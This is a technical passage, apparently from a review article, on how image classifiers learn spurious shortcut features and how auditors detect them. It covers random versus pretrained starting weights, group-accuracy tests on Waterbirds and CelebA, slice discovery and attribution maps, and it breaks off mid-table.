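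On CIFAR-10 and Waterbirds, the skew harmed every network more when it was trained from scratch. (Waterbirds results exclude DeiT-Ti, which Tsoy and Konstantinov could not get to train there from random weights.) On CelebA the difference almost disappeared. One possible reason is that ImageNet's categories include birds, trucks and other objects like those in the first two datasets, but not hair colours, so pretrained weights give less of a head start on CelebA. Another is that CelebA is much larger, which gives a network more opportunity to learn the core feature from scratch. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

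### Which layers are responsible

Tsoy and Konstantinov also asked where in the network the damage arises. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained two copies side by side from the same starting weights. At each step, one copy learned from a batch of clean images and the other from the skewed version of the same batch. They then copied a chosen set of blocks from the first network into the second. In the resulting hybrid, the copied blocks have learned only from clean images and the remaining blocks only from skewed ones.

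Write er for the error on clean test images, θᶜ and θˢ for the networks trained entirely on clean and on skewed data, and θ^(s,A) for a skewed network whose blocks A learned from clean data. The quantity

er(θ^(s,A)) − er(θᶜ)

is the damage that remains after A has had clean data. Tsoy and Konstantinov call it core feature forgetting by the other blocks. The matching measure for the shortcut, spurious feature encoding, is er(θˢ) − er(θ^(c,A)). It gives the damage avoided when the other blocks learn from clean data and only A learns from skewed data.

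For a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the strong digits, the total damage was 41.4 points. Training only the last layer on clean data removed 74% of it, cutting the error from 48% to about 18%, so the earlier layers had kept much of the information needed to recognise the object. The opposite hybrid, with a last layer trained on skewed data on top of clean blocks, showed only about 0.1% of the damage. The fine-tuned ResNet-18 gave nearly the same two percentages, so starting from random weights increased the damage while barely changing how it was divided between the last layer and the rest.

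The starting weights made a larger difference to where the shortcut entered the network. Keeping only the first block clean prevented about 1% of the damage from the strong digits in the fine-tuned DeiT-Ti, compared with 24% in the version trained from scratch. The convolutional networks showed the opposite change on the same images, encoding more of the digit in later blocks when they started from random weights.

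### Yellow birds and human faces

In all the experiments so far, the researchers chose in advance which shortcut to follow. *MODELDIFF* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) instead searches for differences between two training methods without specifying a feature. It compares which training images each kind of network depends on.

For one test image x, they train many networks on random subsets S′ of the training set and record the output of each on x. They then fit a linear approximation,

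f(x, S′) ≈ Σᵢ θₓᵢ · 1[i ∈ S′],

where the last factor is 1 if training image i was in the subset and 0 if it was not. The number θₓᵢ estimates how much including image i changes the output on x. A network that recognises a cat by its fur should depend on training images with similar fur, and a network that uses shape should depend on animals in a similar pose.

Each test image has a list of influences under each training method. Shah and colleagues remove the part of the first method's list that points in the same direction as the second's. They then look for combinations of training images that account for much of what remains across the test set. Each combination identifies a group of test images on which the two methods work differently. A person inspects the group, guesses what its images share, and checks the guess by adding that feature to other images.

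They applied this to ResNet-50s trained on Waterbirds from random weights and from ImageNet weights. One group of images showed yellow landbirds. Adding a small yellow square to test images raised the average probability of "landbird" by 12 percentage points in the networks trained from scratch and lowered it by 4 in the pre-trained ones. Another group showed landbirds with people's faces in the background. Adding a face raised the probability of "landbird" by up to 4 points in the pre-trained networks and lowered it by 1 in those trained from scratch. Larger patches widened both gaps.

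Pre-training had suppressed one shortcut and introduced another. A patch of yellow is easy to detect from the pixels, so a network can learn to find it from random starting weights. A face is much harder to learn from bird pictures, but the ImageNet weights probably already responded to faces, since people appear in many ImageNet photographs. In the terms used earlier, pre-training seems to have raised the face's availability without changing its predictivity.

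### Grey hair

The evidence against random weights being worse comes from *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (Penzel and Denzler, 2026). Penzel and Denzler trained eight architectures on CelebA to separate "young" from "old" faces, each from random weights and from ImageNet weights. Grey hair was the potential shortcut. They used an image-editing model to turn the hair grey in small steps in one test photograph of a young person, and recorded how much the classifier's output changed per step. They did this before training and after each of 100 epochs (passes through the training data).

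The table shows the average change per step, in percentage points, and the number of checks in which the edit flipped the prediction. The figures come from the 2025 version of the paper. Each column lists the pre-trained network first.

| Architecture | Final accuracy (%) | Change per step (points) | Checks with a flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvMixer | 86.1 / 81.5 | 1.45 / 1.14 | 32 / 49 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.4 / 84.4 | 2.01 / 0.38 | 55 / 10 |
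| EfficientNet-B0 | 86.6 / 84.1 | 1.15 / 0.34 | 26 / 3 |
| MobileNetV3-L | 85.9 / 83.1 | 1.38 / 0.21 | 26 / 1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 85.8 / 84.2 | 3.19 / 0.33 | 86 / 5 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 86.0 / 83.6 | 1.80 / 0.24 | 42 / 1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 85.5 / 72.5 | 1.78 / 0.85 | 54 / 55 |
| Swin-S | 85.7 / 50.3 | 2.27 / 0.00 | 67 / 0 |

The pre-trained version was more sensitive to grey hair in all eight cases, although the predictions of two architectures flipped more often when trained from scratch, one slightly and the other considerably. The Swin result is uninformative because that network never learned the task from random weights and its output hardly depended on the image. The ResNet-18 result is more informative because its two versions differed by only one point in accuracy, yet the pre-trained one was five times as sensitive.

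These numbers all come from one face. Penzel and Denzler repeated the test on a second young person, and grey hair had almost no effect whether the network started from random or pre-trained weights. They suggest that this person's visible make-up, which also correlates with "young" in CelebA, may have outweighed the hair. The first result is therefore not enough to conclude that pre-trained networks generally rely more on grey hair than randomly initialised ones.

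### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

Networks trained from scratch on small datasets are often much less accurate than networks that start from pretrained weights. In Shah and colleagues' Waterbirds experiment, average accuracy was 63.9% from random weights and 89.1% from ImageNet weights. On test images with the same 78% share of landbirds as the training set, a classifier that always predicted "landbird" would be more accurate than the networks trained from scratch.

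Low accuracy can make a shortcut look stronger than it is. A network that has barely learned the core feature will misclassify many minority images even if it ignores the shortcut. Its outputs also tend to be less certain, so the same edit to an image can change its probabilities more. For example, an edit that adds 0.5 to the score for "landbird" raises the probability from 50% to 62% in an undecided network, but only from 95% to 97% in a confident one. This may account for part of the yellow square's 12-point effect, but it does not explain why the square had the opposite effect on the pre-trained networks, or why faces affected only the more accurate ones.

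Low accuracy can also hide a shortcut, as it did with the Swin network. In the grey-hair task, the shortcut may even have raised accuracy. Grey hair predicts age in CelebA, and Penzel and Denzler suggest that the pre-trained networks scored higher because they used such correlations.

Training settings matter too. Shah and colleagues, who don't mention pre-training, compared two ways of training CIFAR-10 classifiers. The first used a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 256 images, and the second used a learning rate of 0.02 and batches of 1,024. Adding a small pattern of rectangles raised the probability of "truck" by 2 percentage points under the first and 7 under the second. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) likewise reports that networks trained with higher learning rates were less likely to use background and texture.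 Its tests include ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet itself, which probably started from random weights.

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can have a larger effect than the starting weights. When Tsoy and Konstantinov trained DeiT-Ti from scratch on the skewed CelebA data, the damage was 15.2 points with AdamW and 6.1 points with ordinary stochastic gradient descent. With AdamW, the damage from fine-tuning and from training from scratch differed by only 0.6 points.

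A fair comparison of random and pretrained starting weights would use the same architecture, training images, test images and edits for both. A learning rate that suits fine-tuning may be too low for random weights, so it would be better to tune each start separately by the same criterion and report results over a range of rates. The networks should also reach similar accuracy on images where the shortcut is uninformative. Each should be compared with an otherwise identical network trained on clean data, so that poor overall performance is not mistaken for reliance on the shortcut.

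No experiment here meets all of these conditions, but in a few the two starts gave similar accuracy. After clean training on CIFAR-10, VGG-11 had almost the same error from either start, about 7%. The weak digit then caused 39 points of damage when the model was trained from scratch and 22 when it was fine-tuned, while the strong digit caused 51 and 45. On CelebA, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 also had similar errors from both starts after clean training, and the damage was about the same. In the grey-hair test, the ResNet-18 trained from scratch was less sensitive than the fine-tuned one. Differences in accuracy therefore do not explain every effect of the starting weights, and the direction of the effect varies with the task.

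### Shortcuts inherited from pre-training

Starting weights can carry over a shortcut from the task a network first learned. Wang and Russakovsky (2023), in *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, deliberately created such a case by training a ResNet-50 from random weights to predict the annotated gender of people in CelebA. They also trained three control networks to predict other attributes, such as wearing a hat. They then fine-tuned all four networks on 1,024 portraits for each of 11 further attributes. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rates, meaning how much more often a classifier wrongly detected the attribute in one gender than in the other.

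Networks that started from gender-trained weights were more biased than the controls on four of the eleven attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes) and no more biased on the rest. The inherited bias was stronger when the attribute correlated more closely with gender and when it was harder to learn than gender. More data reduced this bias, and for bags under the eyes, the gender-trained and control networks were similarly biased at about 4,096 portraits.

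Wang and Russakovsky also trained networks for these tasks from random weights. Those networks showed less gender bias than the pre-trained ones but were also less accurate, until training on the full set of about 130,000 portraits brought all the networks to similar results. The smaller bias is hard to interpret because a classifier that detects an attribute poorly in everyone may make similar mistakes for both genders.

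Changing the fine-tuning data removed much of the bias. In one test, Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned a network pretrained on unlabelled images with a method called MoCo. Women made up 20% of the people with bags under their eyes. Raising their share in the fine-tuning data to 30% reduced the difference in false positive rates from 46 to 27 points, and the network ranked the portraits just as well. At 40%, the difference fell to 5 points, but the network ranked the portraits slightly less well.

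Wang and Russakovsky let fine-tuning change every layer. Salman and colleagues had earlier found that biases survived fine-tuning even when the new data did not contain them, and Wang and Russakovsky think this is because some layers stayed frozen in those experiments. A network trained from random weights has no earlier task to inherit a shortcut from, so anyone looking for a shortcut's source can concentrate on the network's own training data and procedure.

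### Variation between runs

Random initialisation also means that two runs on the same data start from different weights, and the order of the images usually differs too. These differences change overall error little. For the ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the strong digits, Tsoy and Konstantinov report an average error of 48.4% with a standard error of 0.3 points over five runs, so a typical run was within about one point of the average.

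Networks with similar error rates can still rely on different features. Two networks that each misclassify 48% of the test images could make exactly the same mistakes or have none in common. Shah and colleagues cite earlier studies in which networks trained with different random seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a run) differed considerably. They therefore compare two training methods by the average effect of an edit over many networks. The yellow square's 12-point effect is one of these averages, so the effect on a single network trained from scratch could be larger or absent.

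Networks trained from random weights seem to differ more internally than their error rates suggest. When Tsoy and Konstantinov estimated how much each block contributed to the damage from the strong digits, the standard errors reached 9 percentage points for ResNet-18s trained from scratch, compared with little more than 1 for fine-tuned ones. Among single-block hybrids, 227 of 2,640 trained from scratch failed to train properly and did worse than both of the networks they came from, compared with only 7 of 3,840 fine-tuned ones. Tsoy and Konstantinov left these failures out of the averages. These figures concern artificial mixtures of clean and skewed training, and none of the studies measures how often two ordinary runs on the same skewed images produce networks that rely on different shortcuts.

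A network's reliance on a shortcut can also change within a single training run. In Penzel and Denzler's experiment, both DenseNet-121s classified the original face correctly after every epoch, but their sensitivity to grey hair rose and fell throughout training, especially in the pre-trained one. Testing one saved network can therefore miss a shortcut that the same network used a few epochs earlier, or that a network trained from another seed would have learned.

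## Reading a shortcut from errors that fall on particular groups

Networks trained on the same skewed images may rely on different features, so an auditor has to test each network. For the first test, the auditor needs only labelled test images and a record of which ones show the suspected shortcut feature, not access to the network's weights.

The auditor calculates accuracy for each combination of label and feature. The most useful comparisons keep the label fixed, such as comparing light cats with dark cats. Comparing light cats with light dogs would mix the effect of colour with any difference in how hard the two animals are to recognise.

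### The pattern that marks a reversal

Suppose a classifier decides a share s of the images by fur colour alone and the rest by shape, and that its accuracy when it uses shape is a. Its group accuracies are then

majority: s + (1 − s)·a

minority: (1 − s)·a.

The gap between majority and minority accuracy is s, the share of images the classifier decides by colour. If a, its accuracy on the other images, is 95%, minority accuracy falls below 50%, worse than a coin toss, once s exceeds 47%. Minority accuracy above 50% doesn't rule out a shortcut, because with s at 40% the classifier would still get 57% of the minority images right, against 97% of the majority.

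Both minority groups, light cats and dark dogs, need checking. A network that can't tell the animals apart might label everything "dog" and get every light cat wrong but every dark dog right. Strong reliance on colour lowers accuracy on both groups to below 50%. The ResNet-18 described earlier mislabelled 77% of the light cats but only 6% of the dark dogs. A general preference for "dog" would also produce this one-sided pattern, but it would lower accuracy on dark cats too.

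In a task with two classes, every error on a minority image goes to the class that the shortcut suggests, since there is no other wrong answer. With more classes, the wrong class that the network picks can indicate whether it used the shortcut. In the ten-class photographs with a planted digit, a network that misclassified images only because they were difficult might spread its errors over the nine wrong classes, with roughly 11% going to the digit's class. If the network relied on the digit, nearly all of its errors would go to that class.

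### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most published group accuracies come from two benchmarks, Waterbirds and CelebA. To make Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto water backgrounds (ocean or lake) or land backgrounds (bamboo or broadleaf forest). Seabirds and waterfowl count as waterbirds, and all other species as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of each class has the matching background. In the validation and test sets, each class is split evenly between the backgrounds, so that the rare combinations have enough images to measure accuracy. CelebA keeps its natural skew in all three sets, with few blond men, because more real portraits cannot be generated. *Mind the GAP* (2024) gives these group sizes.

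| Dataset | Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| | Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| | Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 8,535 | 9,767 |
| | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 8,276 | 7,535 |
| | Blond woman | 22,880 | 2,874 | 2,480 |
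| | Blond man | 1,387 | 182 | 180 |

CelebA differs from the cat-and-dog pattern. Labelling every woman blond and every man non-blond would get only 55% of the training portraits right, while labelling everyone non-blond would get 85%. A network with 95% average accuracy therefore can't be using gender alone. But a classifier that labelled every man non-blond and used hair colour only for women could reach 99%, so the expected sign of a gender shortcut is low accuracy on blond men and little loss of accuracy on the other groups.

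The next table gives accuracies after ordinary training, which minimises the average loss. The ResNet-50 rows come from Sagawa and colleagues' 2019 experiments. The other two rows come from *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020). Averages on Waterbirds weight each group by its share of the training data, because the test set is deliberately balanced.

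| Dataset | Classifier | Starting weights | Average (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50, fully trained | ImageNet | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| | ResNet-50, strong weight penalty | ImageNet | 95.7 | 21.3 |
| | ResNet-50, one epoch | ImageNet | 93.8 | 6.7 |
| | Linear classifier on ResNet-18 features | ImageNet | 95.8 | about 56 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50, fully trained | ImageNet | 94.8 | 41.1 |
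| | ResNet-50, strong weight penalty | ImageNet | 95.8 | 37.8 |
| | ResNet-50, one epoch | ImageNet | 94.6 | 25.0 |
| | ResNet-10, widest version | probably random | 95.4 | below 50 |

Only the last row is likely to describe training from scratch. The 2020 paper mentions no pre-trained weights for its ResNet-10s, and no standard ones exist for the unusual widths it used. Worst-group accuracy was below 50% at every width it tested.

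On Waterbirds, the ResNet-50's average accuracy varies by less than four points across the three training settings, while its worst-group accuracy varies by 53 points. After one epoch, the network misclassifies 93% of the images in its worst group, a nearly complete reversal.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and from ImageNet-pretrained weights. They evaluated both networks after refitting the last layer on images balanced across groups, so the comparison measures how well each network encodes the core feature. The randomly initialised network did much worse on Waterbirds and somewhat worse on CelebA, in line with Tsoy and Konstantinov's results.

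Izmailov and colleagues also refitted the last layer of an ImageNet-trained network that had never been trained on Waterbirds. Its worst-group accuracy was 88.2%, compared with 92.9% for a network fine-tuned on Waterbirds first, so most of the ability to tell the birds apart came from ImageNet. A pre-trained network's high score on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what a network would learn from the 4,795 training pictures alone.

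Even pre-trained networks have no standard worst-group accuracy to compare against. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) trains last layers on features from four frozen pre-trained networks. With ordinary training, worst-group accuracy on the two benchmarks ranged from 20% to 84%.

### How many images the test needs

If the classifier gets a share p of n images right, the 95% interval for its true accuracy on that group is approximately

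p ± 1.96·√(p(1 − p)/n).

With 25 minority images and 50% accuracy, the standard error is 0.10, so the interval runs from about 30% to 70%. This is enough to establish a large gap if the classifier also gets 97% of 475 majority images right, because the gap is then 47 points, give or take 20. The 25 images would show a reversal, meaning below-chance accuracy, only if the classifier got 7 or fewer right, since a coin toss does that badly only about 2% of the time.

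Estimating a group's accuracy to within five percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, takes about 385 images if the accuracy is 50%. The Waterbirds test set has enough images of waterbirds on land to give an interval of roughly four points either way at 60% accuracy. CelebA's test set has only 180 blond men, which gives about seven points either way at 41% accuracy. Estimates can be far less precise on validation data that keep the training skew. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) describes a Waterbirds split with only 13 images in its smallest group.

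The formula is unreliable when accuracy is near 0% or 100%. If a classifier gets none of 25 images right, the formula gives an interval of zero width, though the true accuracy could be as high as about 13%. The Wilson interval, a standard correction, handles such cases.

Picking out the worst group also biases the result downwards. If a classifier's true accuracy is 90% on each of four groups of 25 images, the lowest of the four measured accuracies will be about 84% on average.

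These intervals account for the choice of test images but not for variation in training. In 2020, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group error on CelebA could jump from one epoch to the next, so they averaged it over the last ten epochs. An auditor also needs several runs from different random initial weights to draw a conclusion about a training method rather than one saved network.

### Why a gap is not proof

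A minority group may be harder to classify for reasons unrelated to the suspected feature. For example, a classifier may miss tennis rackets in photographs without people because those rackets are smaller or partly hidden. Waterbirds controls the backgrounds, but its groups still contain different mixtures of species. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changes the mixture of species within the minority group, and most of the training methods it compares then lose worst-group accuracy. Networks on this benchmark usually start from ImageNet weights.

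Wrong labels can also produce a gap. The same paper uses a version of Waterbirds with corrected labels, so the usual version evidently contains some errors. Such errors distort results most in small groups. If annotators had wrongly marked 1% of CelebA's non-blond men as blond, about 670 images would be mislabelled, nearly half as many as the "blond man" training group contains, and a perfect classifier would appear to fail on that group.

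A third possibility is that the classifier relies on something that varies with the suspected feature. Muthukumar, Pedapati and colleagues (2018) investigated such a case in *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*. Commercial gender classifiers had been much less accurate on dark-skinned women than on other groups, and skin colour was the obvious possible cause. The researchers assembled 1,204 portraits of members of parliament from six countries and tested two classifiers on them. One was IBM's Watson service, whose architecture and starting weights are not public. The other was a small convolutional network that they trained on CelebA, with no mention of pre-training.

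| Classifier | Dark-skinned women | Light-skinned women | Dark-skinned men | Light-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson | 82.5% | 98.5% | 99.3% | 99.5% |
| Small network | 70.5% | 86.8% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

To isolate skin colour, the researchers changed the brightness of the skin pixels and left the rest of the face alone. One method shifted every skin pixel by the same amount. A slower, more realistic one matched the pixels' whole range of brightness to another person's. Watson's score runs from 0 for "female" to 1 for "male". Lightening the skin moved the score by no more than 0.1 for 87% of the dark-skinned women with the first method and 77% with the second.

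Muthukumar and colleagues conclude that skin type by itself has a minimal effect. Their figures suggest a small effect rather than none. With the more realistic method of lightening skin, the 95% interval for the average change in score ran from −0.071 to −0.003, which excludes zero. Lightening corrected the answer for 5 of the 212 dark-skinned women with the first method and 9 with the second. Nine women are about 4% of the group, so skin brightness could explain at most about a quarter of Watson's 16-point gap between dark-skinned and light-skinned women.

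Hair length was the next possible explanation, because 29 of 33 misclassified dark-skinned women had short hair. Among short-haired women, Watson correctly classified 75% of those with dark skin and 90% of those with light skin. Among long-haired women, the figures were 92% and 99.5%. Comparing women with similar hair therefore still leaves gaps of 15 and 7.5 points between skin tones.

The researchers then trained new classifiers on faces cropped to exclude the hair, using features from pre-trained networks. The accuracy gap persisted, so unequal accuracy can arise without any information about hair. Watson may still use hair, however, because the researchers didn't test it on the cropped faces.

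The opposite mismatch also occurs, where a classifier relies less on the suspected feature but the gap remains. For *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained ResNet-18s to recognise blond hair in CelebA. They call ordinary training "Scratch", but the name doesn't refer to random initialisation, and they don't state the starting weights. They used an image editor to change features such as facial hair and jawline from male to female or the reverse, and counted how often the prediction changed. They measured the group gap as the largest difference between the sexes in how often the classifier gave a particular answer for people with the same true hair colour.

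| Training method | Flips when sex is edited | Flips when hair length is edited | Group gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.3% | 15.3% | 47.1 |
| Penalty for reacting to sex edits | 2.5% | 20.4% | 51.0 |
| Penalty plus imitation of the ordinary network | 4.4% | 10.9% | 13.2 |

The penalty removed most of the flips caused by sex edits, but the gap between men and women grew. Jung and colleagues attribute this to hair length, which correlates with sex in CelebA but stays the same when only the face changes. In the second row, the network appears to have replaced one shortcut with another. The third method made the network less sensitive to both features and closed most of the gap. Such a gap therefore needn't mean that the classifier uses the facial features that distinguish men from women.

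### Varying how strongly the network encodes an attribute

A more direct check is to change how much information about the attribute a network contains and see whether the gap changes too. *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) does this with chest X-rays. Its main example is a classifier for effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, with the patient's age as the suspected shortcut. The networks started from weights learned on other images. The procedure has five steps.

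1. Train the classifier in the ordinary way and measure how its errors vary with age. Brown and colleagues fitted one curve for patients with the condition and one for those without, and averaged the steepness of the two. A value of 0 means no trend with age, and 0.01 means that performance changes by about 10% per decade of life.

2. Measure how strongly the network encodes age, using a linear probe on its second-to-last layer. A smaller prediction error means stronger encoding. Guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, while a network trained specifically to predict age had an error of 6.4 years.

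3. Train new versions with a second output that predicts age. At each step, the layers shared by both outputs change according to

   θ ← θ − η·(∇L_condition + λ·∇L_age),

   where θ stands for the shared weights, η for the learning rate, and the two L terms for the losses on the condition and on age. A positive λ makes the shared layers encode age more strongly, a negative λ removes information about age, and zero gives ordinary training.

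4. Repeat this over a wide range of λ with several random seeds. Brown and colleagues used 25 values and five seeds, making 125 networks. They measured encoding, the age gap and diagnostic performance for each, and excluded networks that diagnosed poorly.

5. Calculate the rank correlation between encoding and the gap. If networks that encode age more strongly also have larger gaps, the gap depends at least partly on age information.

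The researchers checked the procedure by changing the age skew of the training data. In the original data, patients with effusion were about three years older on average than those without. They made one version with a difference of 11 years and another with almost none. Since a larger age error means weaker encoding of age, a negative correlation between age error and the gap indicates a shortcut. The correlation was −0.67 in the more skewed data, −0.22 in the original data and 0.12 in the balanced data, where it was not statistically significant.

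The same experiment again shows that a network can encode an attribute without relying on it. Among networks that predicted age with similar errors of 8.5 to 9.5 years, performance varied by 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data, but by only 1.6% after training on the balanced data.

Brown and colleagues also tested a classifier of skin conditions. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age, and it missed acne more often in older patients. But the correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), so they found no clear evidence of a shortcut. They suggest that acne may look different or be labelled less reliably in older people.

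The negative result for acne leaves open whether the networks used a shortcut. The correlation of −0.18 is close to the −0.22 that counted as evidence of a shortcut for effusion, and with about 125 networks in each test, the difference is well within chance.

The procedure does not require pre-trained weights, but training from scratch could take more compute because encoding may vary more between runs, and Brown and colleagues warn that the test is unreliable unless λ consistently changes the encoding. The procedure also needs age labels for the training images, which an auditor may not have.

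### When nobody has labelled the feature

Without attribute labels, an auditor has to find the groups from the errors. Checking only low-confidence images can miss these groups. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) let classifiers abstain when their confidence was low. On CelebA, with a ResNet-50 initialised from ImageNet weights, this raised average accuracy but lowered accuracy on the worst group. Among images of blond men, the network's most confident predictions were the most likely to be wrong.

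Mistakes made early in training are a better guide. A network often learns the shortcut first and memorises the minority images later, so the training images it gets wrong after a few epochs should include many from the minority groups. Just Train Twice (JTT), a method from 2021, trains a network briefly, lists the training images it gets wrong, and then trains a second network with each listed image counted many times. An auditor can stop after making the list and look for a feature that the images share.

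The one-epoch ResNet-50s in the accuracy table above give an idea of how useful such a list would be. On Waterbirds, the network classified 86.2% of the training images correctly, but only 7.1% of its worst group. If that group was waterbirds on land, as is usual, the list would hold about 660 images, including 52 of the 56 waterbirds on land. They would make up 8% of the list, compared with 1.2% of the training set. On CelebA, the same calculation gives a list of about 14,000 images, of which 8% are blond men, ten times their share of the data. After full training, both networks fitted their training images almost perfectly, so the list would be nearly empty.

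These networks started from ImageNet weights. Choosing when to stop training is harder with random weights. The ResNet-18 that Lim and colleagues trained from scratch on their version of Waterbirds initially classified every image as "landbird". On the standard training set, a list of such a network's errors would contain all 1,113 waterbirds and no landbirds. Only 5% of the listed birds would be on land, the same share as in the waterbird class as a whole, so the list could not be used to tell that the background mattered.

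Published tests mostly measure how well these methods repair a classifier, not how often they identify the shortcut. *UnLearning from Experience to Avoid Spurious Correlations* (2024) lists worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds with a ResNet-50 as 60.0% for ordinary training, 86.7% for JTT and 89.0% for its own method, which trains two networks together. JTT used some group labels to choose settings such as the stopping time, while the paper's own method used none. The ordinary and JTT results started from ImageNet weights, but the starting weights for the paper's own method are unclear.

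Another approach is to sort a labelled test set into slices, which are groups of similar images on which the classifier makes similar errors. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues published in 2022, does this with CLIP, a model pre-trained on captioned pictures. CLIP turns both images and phrases into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture lies close to phrases that describe it. Domino assumes that each image belongs to one of several hidden slices and fits

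P(z, y, ŷ) = Σⱼ P(j) · P(z | j) · P(y | j)^γ · P(ŷ | j)^γ,

where z is the image's embedding, y its true label, ŷ the classifier's prediction and j the slice. The number γ controls how much the labels and predictions count relative to appearance. With γ at zero, the method would group images by appearance alone. With a larger γ, light cats that the classifier calls "dog" tend to form a slice separate from cats that it gets right.

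Domino then describes each slice in words. It takes the average embedding of the images in the slice, subtracts the average for the whole class, and looks for the phrases closest to the difference. For the light cats, a good result would be "a white cat". In 1,235 tests with known hidden groups, Domino found the right group 36% of the time, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and produced the group's exact name in 35% of tests. These tests included medical recordings as well as images, and rare or mislabelled groups as well as spurious correlations, so neither figure measures how often Domino detects shortcuts in image classifiers trained from scratch.

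Recent work has not filled that gap. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (2026) tests a newer way of inferring groups, but it trains only small digit classifiers from scratch. Its networks for Waterbirds, CelebA and skin images all start from ImageNet weights. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for medical images, combines slice discovery with probes and group comparisons, so an auditor can check a suspected shortcut in more than one way.

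Slices found by searching for errors need a second test on new images. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate everywhere and a program divides the test set into 50 arbitrary slices of 25 images. The worst slice will be about 75% accurate by chance. To check a slice described as "white cats", the auditor should collect new pictures of white and dark cats, label each cat's colour, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two groups as before.

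## Attribution maps of a single prediction and whether they can be trusted

Group accuracies can show that a classifier fails on light cats, but not which part of a picture led to the wrong answer. To find that part, researchers often use an attribution map, which scores each pixel or region of one image by its contribution to one prediction. Software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the picture. Researchers can make a map from a single image without group labels, but most methods need access to the network's weights.

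### How four kinds of map are made

Each method below starts from S(x), the score the network gives one class for image x before converting scores to probabilities. The auditor can choose any class, not only the predicted one.

The simplest map is the input gradient,

E(x) = ∂S/∂x.

The computer runs the same backward calculation as in training, but works out how the score responds to each pixel instead of how the loss responds to each weight. A large value for a pixel means that changing it slightly would change the score a lot.

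Input gradients can miss a feature that already has its full effect. Suppose the score rises one-for-one with a watermark's brightness up to 0.5 and then stays level. If the brightness is 1, the gradient is zero, although removing the watermark would lower the score by 0.5.

Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients on the way from a baseline image x̄, usually all black, to the real one:

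Eᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + t(x − x̄))/∂xᵢ dt.

In practice, the computer blends the two images in, say, 50 steps, averages the gradient for pixel i over the steps, and multiplies the average by the pixel's difference from the baseline. The gradient for the watermark is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average is 0.5 and the watermark gets a score of 0.5. The scores of all the pixels add up to S(x) − S(x̄).

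Grad-CAM scores regions instead of pixels. A network's last convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, small grids of numbers that each record where the layer detected a certain pattern. If Aᵏ is the k-th feature map and Z is the number of cells in it, then

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

map = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

The first line measures how strongly the class score depends on pattern k, averaged over the grid. The second adds up the feature maps with those weights and sets negative values to zero, so the result doesn't show evidence against the chosen class. The software then enlarges the result to the size of the picture. For a ResNet-18 and a picture of 224×224 pixels, the grid is 7×7, so each value covers 32×32 pixels. To see why a network called a cat "dog", the auditor has to make the map for "dog".

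Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides up the score itself. Each neuron passes its share of the score, called its relevance R, back to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) · Rⱼ,

where zᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron i to neuron j, usually the activation of i times the weight between them. The computer starts with the class score and repeats the step layer by layer until it reaches the pixels. The total stays the same throughout.

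The rule has several versions. LRP-ε adds a small number to the denominator to keep it away from zero, and LRP-αβ treats positive and negative contributions separately. Suppose a neuron has a relevance of 3 and its two inputs contributed 4 and −1. The basic rule gives the inputs 4 and −1, while LRP-αβ with the common settings α = 2 and β = −1 gives them 6 and −3. Both pairs add up to 3, but the individual values differ, so two maps of the same prediction can differ because of the settings alone.

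### A shortcut pixel in a linear classifier

The two-feature example from earlier shows a map working as intended. Let each number be one pixel. The first pixel carries the core feature, with size 1. The second, in a corner, carries the shortcut, with size 2, and agrees with the label in 95% of the training images. After one gradient step with a learning rate of 2, the classifier's score for "cat" is

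f = 1·x₁ + 1.8·x₂.

The table shows the maps for two cats. In a linear classifier, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a black (zero) baseline both assign each pixel its weight times its value. Grad-CAM does not apply because the classifier has no convolutional layer.

| Image | Map | Core pixel | Corner pixel | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority cat (1, 2) | Gradient | 1 | 1.8 | |
| | Integrated Gradients, LRP | 1 | 3.6 | 4.6 |
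| Minority cat (1, −2) | Gradient | 1 | 1.8 | |
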